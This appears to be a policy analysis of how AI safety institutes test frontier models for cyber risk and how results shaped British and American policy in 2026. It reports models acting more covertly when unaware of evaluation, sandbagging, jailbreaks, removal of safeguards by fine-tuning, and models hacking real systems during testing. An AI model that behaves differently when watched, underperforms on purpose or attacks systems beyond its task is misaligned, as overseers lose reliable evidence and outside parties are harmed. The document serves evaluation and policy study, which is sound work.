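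There is also evidence that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model showed more covert behaviour when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

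*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, has more mixed results. Among runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% were unsafe when the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 39% when it didn't. An especially obvious hazard could also explain this gap by making a model both more suspicious and more careful. The researchers didn't find that awareness of being tested systematically influenced outcomes. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it still carried out the hazardous instruction.

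Evaluators can't rule out awareness of being tested just because a model never mentions it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers measuring unspoken awareness an open research problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measured.

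A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of what it tends to do than for tests of what it can do. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't, so any reassuring result from tests such as AISI's simulations of unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra is open to doubt. In contrast, Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack whether or not it suspected a test. Capability tests are vulnerable mainly to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. AISI has studied ten methods of detecting it.

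### From capability to risk

Even a perfect capability test would measure only part of a model's risk. The harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards remain, what attackers could already do without it and how well defenders respond.

Invented figures show how much access limits, safeguards and defenders can matter. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year at small companies, and 50 succeed. A new model completes 30% of simulated attacks. If every criminal could use it freely and real networks were as weak as the simulated ones, 300 break-ins would succeed. Now suppose that access limits and safeguards keep 90% of the criminals from using the model, and that defenders stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded in the simulation. The 100 attempts with the model would produce 15 break-ins and the 900 without it would produce 45, for a total of 60. With the same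 test score, the model adds 250 break-ins in the first case and 10 in the second.

A safety institute can measure some of these factors better than others. It can test safeguards directly, but a new jailbreak may make the result out of date. It can use human uplift studies to estimate how much the model adds to what people can do without it. To learn what real criminals can already do, it needs help from the police and intelligence agencies.

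Developers mostly decide who gets access to a model, but AISI points out that once a model is open, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. Keeping a model closed may delay the spread of its abilities for only a limited time. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

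Defence is the hardest factor to test. An institute can simulate security software and a team that responds to alerts, but it can't learn from a simulation how quickly thousands of hospitals and local councils will install a patch.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* sets out a method for turning test results into an estimate of risk. Analysts describe a scenario, break it into measurable factors and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how much a model with those scores would help an attacker, and combine the answers into an overall estimate. The researchers have built nine such models of cyberattacks. The method lets others challenge each assumption, but the crucial step from a test score to real help for an attacker still relies on expert judgement.

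Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview point to GPT-5.5, which matched that model on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without leading to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a high score as a forecast of disaster. It is weaker as evidence of safety, because GPT-5.5 had been out for only a couple of months and attackers may need time to put a new tool to use.

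### Which decisions the evidence can carry

Governments can act before they have proof of harm. A water company that finds signs of contamination tells its customers to boil their water without waiting for someone to fall ill. Similarly, a precaution against a dangerous model can be worthwhile if its cost is small compared with the harm it might prevent. If delaying a release for a month would cost £20 million and prevent an attack costing £2 billion, the delay would be worth its cost if the chance of an attack were above 1%.

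Officials often can't agree on such a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that policymakers have other tools for handling uncertainty and need not rely on experts' guesses at probabilities. One approach is to check whether the decision would be the same across the range of plausible results. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete The Last Ones more than 5% of the time. Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 is enough to require them, because even the bottom of the interval is about 7%. If the threshold were 50%, neither 3 of 10 nor 6 of 10 would be enough to tell whether the safeguards were required.

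AISI wants to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. That would make it harder for a developer with a launch date or an official with a policy to defend to reinterpret a result after seeing it. Officials also need to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, how many attempts they made and which safeguards were on. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), calls good reporting a prerequisite for informed decisions.

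The stronger and harder to reverse the decision, the more evidence it should require:

| Evidence | Decision it can support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A surprising score on a quick automated test | More testing, with a short delay if necessary | A check for shortcuts and a more realistic test |
| Several confirmed completions of a realistic attack on an undefended network | Staged access, stronger safeguards and early help for defenders | Results against defended networks and a test of the release version's safeguards |
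| Success against realistic defences, safeguards that testers can get past, and a credible estimate of serious added harm | Refusal of release until the developer lowers the risk | Evidence that the developer's fixes work |
| Repeated failure despite thorough elicitation and large budgets | Release with monitoring and later retests | Proof that the model is safe, which testing cannot supply |

On the published evidence, the Mythos Preview results support staged access. They don't justify refusing release altogether, because AISI had neither shown that the model could defeat a well-defended network nor estimated how much harm the model would add. Staged access gives defenders time to repair their systems, and officials can widen or narrow it as they learn more.

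Delaying a release as a precaution can also do harm. Companies could use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses, so a delay may leave them exposed for longer. And if any remaining uncertainty were enough to block a release, no model would pass, since even 3,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a later one. A workable standard has to define what evidence from developers would be good enough.

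Evidence that would justify only staged access for a closed model may be reasonable grounds for opposing the publication of a model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run their own copy. Once the weights are public, a government can't limit them to a few trusted users or withdraw them if something goes wrong.

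## Have test results changed policy so far?

Test results have prompted governments to issue security warnings and have probably helped AISI win ministers' attention and money. They have not yet led to a national law in Britain or the United States that requires developers to fix problems found in testing.

It is hard to show that a test result changed policy, because a government may act after a test for unrelated reasons. The evidence is strongest when the result came before the decision, the decision-makers cited it, and no other event explains the decision equally well.

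### Mythos Preview and the American order

Just over six weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House had an executive order on frontier models ready for Trump to sign. This was a sharp change for an administration that had been hostile to AI regulation. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* in mid-May that officials were being dragged "kicking and screaming" into accepting a role in supervising releases. By then the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the model, and the intelligence agencies were fighting the department for control.

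The draft order included a 90-day government review before release. Accounts differ on whether developers would have had to submit to it. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the review as mandatory and reported that the draft gave the government formal authority to evaluate models. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May, saying the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The version he signed in private on 2 June allows up to 30 days of access and is explicitly voluntary, which makes the review weaker than the draft's under either account.

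Anthropic's announcement explains the change in policy better than any government test does. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and The Next Web saw the order's clearinghouse for finding and patching such flaws as a direct response to that discovery. AISI's published tests, by contrast, used simulated targets.

AISI may still have had an indirect influence. Companies gain from making their products sound powerful, and a test by an allied government made Anthropic's claims harder to dismiss as marketing. But this is a guess about what persuaded American officials, and The Next Web's account of the order mentions no test result.

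Other considerations determined how strong the order would be. AI companies objected that a mandatory review would slow American innovation, put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms that faced no such review, and set a precedent for government gatekeeping. The Next Web called these objections decisive. Capability tests don't address any of them. Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous, but not how much a three-month delay would hurt an American company or whether a Chinese competitor would catch up.

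The clearest example of a test that preceded government action but had little effect on it comes from the same month as the order. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. Officials also reportedly briefed the centre's head, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision.

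The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to work with the company on restoring access. CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and later approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

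In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so a test result may have changed an official's mind without any public record of it. Transformer's account relies partly on anonymous sources, so it is good evidence of who took part in the argument but weaker evidence of what persuaded them.

The voluntary framework that followed the order may give tests more influence, though perhaps not over releases. Reed, in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, argues that its real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both cyber offence and defence. On that view, an alarming result would change what the security agencies prepare for but might not change the developer's plans.

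### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

In Britain, AISI could raise its concerns much more directly with the prime minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, sets out the concerns of AISI's directors in four pages. Burnham had taken office in July.

The letter's main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable successor, which then develops the next. The directors wrote that this had come much closer in recent months. Burnham told MPs that the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human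 control, calls for global action*.

Inc. Russia published a fuller summary of the evidence. The directors drew on three years of AISI's research into what models can do, how they behave and how well safeguards work. They also used data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company had recorded no case of a model developed entirely without people.

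The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. By September, the agents' work would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at OpenAI's public prices.

These figures show how much of their work the companies have handed to AI, not whether each new model will produce a better one faster. The directors acknowledged much of this. They said that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. They also noted that many of the statistics came from the developers' internal assessments. The letter's most alarming point was therefore an expert judgement based largely on company data and only partly on AISI's own tests.

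Their argument about oversight applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check the work, and errors those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A government that relies on testing models shortly before launch would learn about these models late, or not at all.

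Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and he quoted it on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for international agreement on four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
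- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the group's summit in November 2027. AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

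Both the institute's work and a recent cyberattack may have influenced Burnham. He cited the institute openly, and the letter came before the announcement, which seem to be strong evidence of the institute's influence. But in the previous week, a cyberattack had also forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though nobody had established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

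The order of events weakens the case that the letter was the sole cause. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, so he had already taken up the subject, although he had also been talking to AISI around that time. Amodei had published an essay that month proposing independent evaluators, testing and audits, which overlap with Burnham's guardrails.

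Commentators disagreed more about how much credit Andy Burnham deserved than about the causes. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him in July, and Tom Ough's remark in UnHerd that it took both the DWP attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised". Both comments underplay what he did in between. By 9 September he had given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, and by October there was a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce.

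The DWP attack probably made AI urgent for Burnham, while AISI supplied much of what he then said about it. The attack is enough to explain why his announcement ordered an investigation into it and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. It does not explain his warning about AI that builds its successors, since nobody has suggested that such a system attacked the DWP. On that subject he followed AISI closely.

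So far Burnham has committed Britain to a negotiation. The standards AISI planned to draft for the industry, on monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk, are voluntary. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. He will also need the cooperation of the United States, home to most of the leading developers. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasted his position with that of Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

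### More money for AISI

A month earlier, on 24 October 2026, the government had already promised AISI an additional £120 million. This is nearly twice the institute's annual budget of £66 million, though it may be spread over several years. A further £100 million was to pay for a national biosecurity laboratory that would use AI to detect and track biological threats.

Ministers presented the package as protection for infrastructure, public services and businesses. The Straits Times' report of the announcement mentions no particular test result, but it does mention several incidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security breaches during testing, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws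 in PHP, a widely used programming language. The shutdowns came two days before the pledge, probably too late to determine its size, but the earlier incidents could well have affected it.

AISI's record is a more plausible influence on policy than any single test result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting technical staff to government despite lower pay. Even if incidents created the demand for spending on AI safety, three years of testing helped make AISI an established institution and the obvious one for a minister to fund.

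The American institute had no such success after Mythos. It had about $15 million for 2026, made up of its regular $10 million and about half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which was split over two years. Transformer reported that some members of Congress wanted to authorise much more, but a rule tied to the House Appropriations Committee's spending ceiling stopped them from introducing their amendments. Mythos had alarmed both governments, so differences in politics and budget procedure probably explain more of the funding gap than differences in evidence.

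A larger budget lets AISI test the models it receives more thoroughly, but does not entitle it to receive them. In September, LBC relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government responded that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before.

### The British law that has not appeared

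A statute could create that right, and the governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In November 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that, according to officials, AISI had tested 16 models without any statutory footing. The government had promised legislation to underpin the institute's powers, which would make it easier to work with more companies.

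By December 2025 there was still no bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article by a frustrated supporter of the manifesto promise, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay, though ministers may have had other explanations.

In the same month, the government published AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. AISI's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

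AISI's test results could be used to argue for a law, because no developer's protections had held, or for voluntary measures, because the time a jailbreak took had increased roughly 40-fold. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's report was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

Evaluators have good reasons to leave policy to elected ministers, but this also lets ministers welcome test results without saying what they will do about them. AISI has a further reason for caution, because it depends on developers' goodwill for access and might lose some of it by campaigning for binding rules. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described it in October as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder.

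The evidence became much stronger in 2026. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie conceded that the case for the manifesto promise had relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities, but argued that Mythos had made them real. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the House of Commons science committee asked the AI minister, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements.

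Narayan made his fullest public statement on the subject on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, adding that the government would not "look to law alone". The government also planned to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including better ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, but that bill mainly concerns operators of essential services. Burnham's announcement of 30 November did not include a bill on frontier models either.

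Ministers did not explain in either statement what had become of the manifesto promise. The government came closest to giving a public reason in September, when a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that the risks did not stop at national borders and that no country could tackle them alone. That is a sensible reason to seek a G20 agreement, but a poor one for not giving AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain. Parliament could create that right without waiting for other countries, although a developer might respond by keeping a model out of the British market.

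AISI's test results have grown more alarming, but there is still no bill. This suggests that weak evidence was not the main obstacle and that ministers were weighing other things, such as parliamentary time, investment and relations with Washington, although they have not said so in these statements. The results may still have strengthened the case for any law Parliament eventually passes.

### Security advice

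Test results have had a much quicker effect on the advice that governments give to organisations at risk. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two ministers wrote to British business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained that the most serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were now becoming capable of the same work.

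According to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* and the trade body techUK, the ministers cited AISI's finding that the model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had tested before. They urged companies to improve basic security and prepare for incidents. Anthropic's announcement would probably have prompted some warning anyway, and the head of the NCSC published his own letter in the Financial Times at about the same time. Still, AISI's result gave ministers a government finding to cite alongside the company's claims.

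A stronger example followed on 1 December, when AISI published its results from Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. Unlike in AISI's earlier simulations, the testers did not plant a route for the attacker to find, so the models had to discover their own way to take control of the research systems.

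OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK's hardest cybersecurity test in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The slower GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

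The NCSC responded the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called on organisations to reassess their defences urgently. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the agency said cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and told organisations to take old systems offline and disconnect anything that did not need the internet. Although the urgency was new, Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was.

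Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported Haigh's warning that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

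A test's influence is easier to see here than in any of the other cases, because the NCSC explicitly based its advice on AISI's result, published the two together and had helped to review the network that the models defeated. Even without the test, the DWP attack and November's surge in reported incidents would have justified a warning. According to TRT Haber, AISI had also shared the findings with Burnham before he spoke to MPs on 30 November. The findings may have added to his alarm, though the published accounts of his evidence focus on the letter.

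Security advice is easy to change in response to test results. The NCSC can issue it without a new law or a developer's consent, and if the threat proves smaller than expected, most organisations will still have needed the repairs they paid for. Restricting a model is harder because officials need the legal power to do it and must accept the losses to the developer and its customers. The American government had such a power in June and used it against Anthropic, apparently with little regard for its own evaluators' findings.

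## What does it mean to expect a developer to fix a risk before wide release?

Britain has no law on frontier models, so the expectation that developers will fix dangerous flaws before release comes from a few short statements that ministers, officials and companies made between 2023 and 2025. The statements differ on which flaws matter and how late developers can fix them.

### From Bletchley to "widely used"

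The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the statement from the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023. In it, ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta acknowledged that new models need rigorous risk assessment before and after deployment.

The wording does not clearly require developers to fix risks. Under it, developers have "responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing" and "the technical means of mitigating risks and addressing vulnerabilities". The most natural reading is that developers have a duty to test but are merely able to mitigate. The participants probably meant that developers should use those means, but they set no deadline for a repair and no consequence for a bad result.

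Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described the agreement in stronger terms, saying in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that people shouldn't rely on companies to "mark their own homework". Governments would now have a role in testing, but nobody announced who would decide what to do about the results.

The companies noticed this gap within three months. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that they wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if the institute found faults. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) quotes a government spokesperson as saying of the companies that, if the tests found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching".

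This is the plainest version of the expectation, and it sets a deadline, which the Bletchley statement does not. But it does not specify which action is relevant or who decides. The Financial Times' sources pointed out that companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of AISI's tests.

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they planned to stay below them (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue developing and deploying it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations. If no mitigation could bring a risk below the threshold, the companies promised "not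 to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The signatories included the leading American developers, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a DSIT press release that the government was testing leading models alongside the companies that build them, to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". On this wording, the government and the companies share the repair work, and the deadline moves from launch to wide use. But AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so Narayan can't have meant that developers must fix every vulnerability before wide use.

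### Which risks count?

The Seoul commitments cover only severe risks. The Bletchley participants also wanted tests for "significant societal harms", and the 2024 spokesperson referred simply to risks. AISI found that a model gave teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' wealth. This would probably count as a societal harm under the Bletchley statement, but a company would be unlikely to treat it as a severe risk under the Seoul commitments.

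Narayan's word, "vulnerabilities", covers some minor problems and may miss some serious ones. A trick that makes a chatbot insult people is a vulnerability, but it hardly endangers the public. A model that could design a weapon but reliably refused to might have no vulnerability to report, yet it could still be dangerous if someone stole it and removed the refusals.

The Seoul companies also chose their own thresholds. They agreed to take input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. The companies also said they should consider outside evaluations, which include AISI's, but the British government has no special say over an American company's threshold.

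According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the end of the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Without them, two companies with identical test results can reach opposite conclusions about whether to release a model.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of possible company policies published the week before Bletchley, suggests that developers define thresholds through specific observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. A developer could also set a lower "buffer" threshold. For example, a developer that would never release a model with a 10% safeguard failure rate might start work on a fix at 5%.

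### What counts as a fix?

A developer can change the model, the protections around it or who may use it. It can retrain the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block dangerous requests and answers, or monitor accounts and ban those that misuse the model. It can also check customers' identities, restrict access, or delay or cancel the release.

These measures reduce different parts of the risk. Retraining and filters make a dangerous request less likely to succeed. Identity checks reduce the number of people who can make one. A ban stops someone from trying again with the same account, but it may come after the model has given a harmful answer.

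A fix can also be too narrow. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards against biological misuse had improved considerably at some companies, but that the same systems were often much easier to jailbreak for other harmful purposes. One explanation is that developers sometimes build a monitoring system for a single category of request.

Even a good fix may only make an attack harder. The 40-fold rise in the time AISI's experts needed to find a jailbreak should deter many people, since AISI expected novices to need far longer than experts. But if an expert published a new jailbreak, novices could use it without spending hours finding their own.

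Delaying a release helps if the developer uses the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, or if others use it to prepare, but delay alone doesn't fix the risk. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious users can exploit it. Cancelling a release may also only postpone the risk, because the cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly and another developer may soon release one.

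Finally, someone has to check that the fix works. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies, a computer scientist at AISI, said that after the institute shares its findings, companies usually "try to fix it, report something back to us". The developer's report is useful but weaker evidence than a second test by the institute.

### Who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable?

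Under the Seoul commitments, the company decides whether to release a model by setting a risk threshold, estimating the residual risk and comparing the two. AISI provides evidence but has said since 2024 that it doesn't take responsibility for release decisions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) likewise describes AISI's work as helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

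The practical argument for this arrangement is that a developer knows how its customers use its models and what its monitoring can detect, while an outside evaluator may have had the new model for only a few weeks. But the developer also loses revenue when it delays a launch, and most of the harm from a bad decision could fall on other people. Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework still applies if the government helps test a model but the company decides which results are acceptable.

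The companies' written policies give limited reassurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%. A policy that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get only 54%. These scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a company might behave better or worse than its policy requires.

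Some observers saw the problem as soon as the companies signed. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said it was "absolutely crucial" where the thresholds sit and whether the mitigations are adequate, but noted that the commitments didn't settle either question and that both are hard to write into a promise. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

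The UK government's 2023 menu contains a more demanding procedure. When a model reached a threshold, the developer would tell the government and propose mitigations. After putting them in place, it would reassess the remaining risk and report again before deployment. It might accept the risk only if it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from British health and safety law.

Reducing a risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" can require more than meeting a threshold. Suppose a company will accept a safeguard failure rate of up to 5%, its safeguards fail 4% of the time, and a day's work would cut the rate to 1%. The company has met its threshold, but the risk isn't yet as low as reasonably practicable. However, the government stressed that it was not requiring any of the policies it listed.

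### When is a release "wide"?

None of the statements defines wide use, but the 2023 menu distinguishes several stages of deployment. These include small-scale use inside the company, large-scale release to the public, and irreversible release, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.

Internal use is not wide release in the ordinary sense, but it can still cause harm. OpenAI and Anthropic models, some of them not yet released, have been involved in security breaches during testing. A developer that waits until just before public launch to fix a model's behaviour may be too late to prevent this kind of harm. The Effective Altruism Forum post expressed regret that the Seoul commitments did not cover internal deployment, although the companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life.

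Partner access is harder to classify. A release to 20 banks is narrow if only their security teams use the model. But if one of those banks puts the model in an app with 10 million customers, it is in wide use even though the developer still has only 20 clients.

Releasing a chatbot to the public is a wide release by any sensible definition, but there can be a short gap between launch and wide use. Under a literal reading of Narayan's phrase, a developer could launch on Monday and fix a known problem on Tuesday, before many people had tried the model. That would be too late under the 2024 answer, in which the government expected action "ahead of launching". Launch is the safer deadline because a popular model can attract users very quickly.

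The number of users is also a poor measure of whether the developer can correct a mistake. A developer can withdraw a popular chatbot but not a model that 200 people have downloaded. The UK government therefore recommended small-scale or reversible releases before large-scale or irreversible ones. It also suggested a new risk assessment when a model gains tools, since internet access can make an existing chatbot more dangerous even if the number of users stays the same.

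### Why downloadable models are harder to repair

When people use a closed model, their requests go to computers that the developer controls. If the developer finds a weakness, it can install a better filter or replace the model, and users get the change the next time they send a request. The developer can also suspend customers who misuse the model.

Because a downloadable, or open-weight, model runs on computers that other people control, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it or delete old copies. The AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a better replacement may persuade people to abandon the old version. Neither measure would do much about someone who wanted the old version because it was dangerous.

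Users can also remove the protections by running the model without its filters or, if the developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, by fine-tuning it to comply. According to AISI, users need only minutes and a few dozen examples to undo current attempts to make models resist such tampering.

Filtering the training data is more promising. If a developer removes hazardous biological material before training, the model learns little of it, so a user has less dangerous knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models and found that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, with no loss of general ability. AISI, which collaborated on the research, said filtering could be more than ten times as effective as defences added after training.

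The protection may not last in every kind of model. In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A developer also has to filter the data before training the model, while a safety institute usually tests the model afterwards. If the institute finds dangerous knowledge, the developer may have to repeat much of the training to remove it.

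### Ten days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a closed chatbot on 20 May. On 10 May, a safety institute reports that the safeguard against helping users make a dangerous pathogen failed in 40 of 500 attempts, or 8%. If attempts were independent, a user who tried ten times would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92^10).

The developer could respond in four ways:

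- **Ship:** It launches on 20 May without changing the safeguard.
- **Patch and retest:** It improves the safeguard, asks the institute to test it again, and launches if the results are good enough.
- **Release to selected users:** It gives the model to 50 vetted organisations on 20 May and repairs the safeguard before the public launch.
- **Postpone:** It gives the model to nobody outside the company until it has repaired the safeguard.

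| Response | Bletchley statement, 2023 | Government's answer, 2024 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Narayan's phrase, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Arguably met, since testing took place | Not met, unless no action was "relevant" | Met if the company judges the risk to be below its threshold | Not met |
| Patch and retest | Met | Met if the patch works | Met if the company judges the remaining risk to be below its threshold | Met if the patch works |
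| Release to selected users | Met | Unclear, because "launching" might include this release | Met if the company judges that limited access keeps the risk below its threshold | Met if the repair comes before wide use |
| Postpone | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The Seoul commitments contain the only explicit promise to withhold a model, but they could still allow the developer to release this one unchanged. The company might conclude that the residual risk was below its threshold because a novice would still lack the laboratory skills to make the pathogen. The government's 2024 answer is vaguer but would be harder to satisfy, because the developer would have to explain why a known failure in such a safeguard required no action.

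Patching and retesting in time would be difficult. If the patch took three days, the institute would have a week left to retest, but AISI's lightest round of testing takes one to two weeks. Some evaluators have had even less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

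The institute would also need to try new attacks. If the developer had trained a filter on the 40 successful attempts, the filter might recognise those and miss others. The institute should also test ordinary questions, because a filter that blocked everything about microbes would do well in the retest but prevent biology students from getting the help they need.

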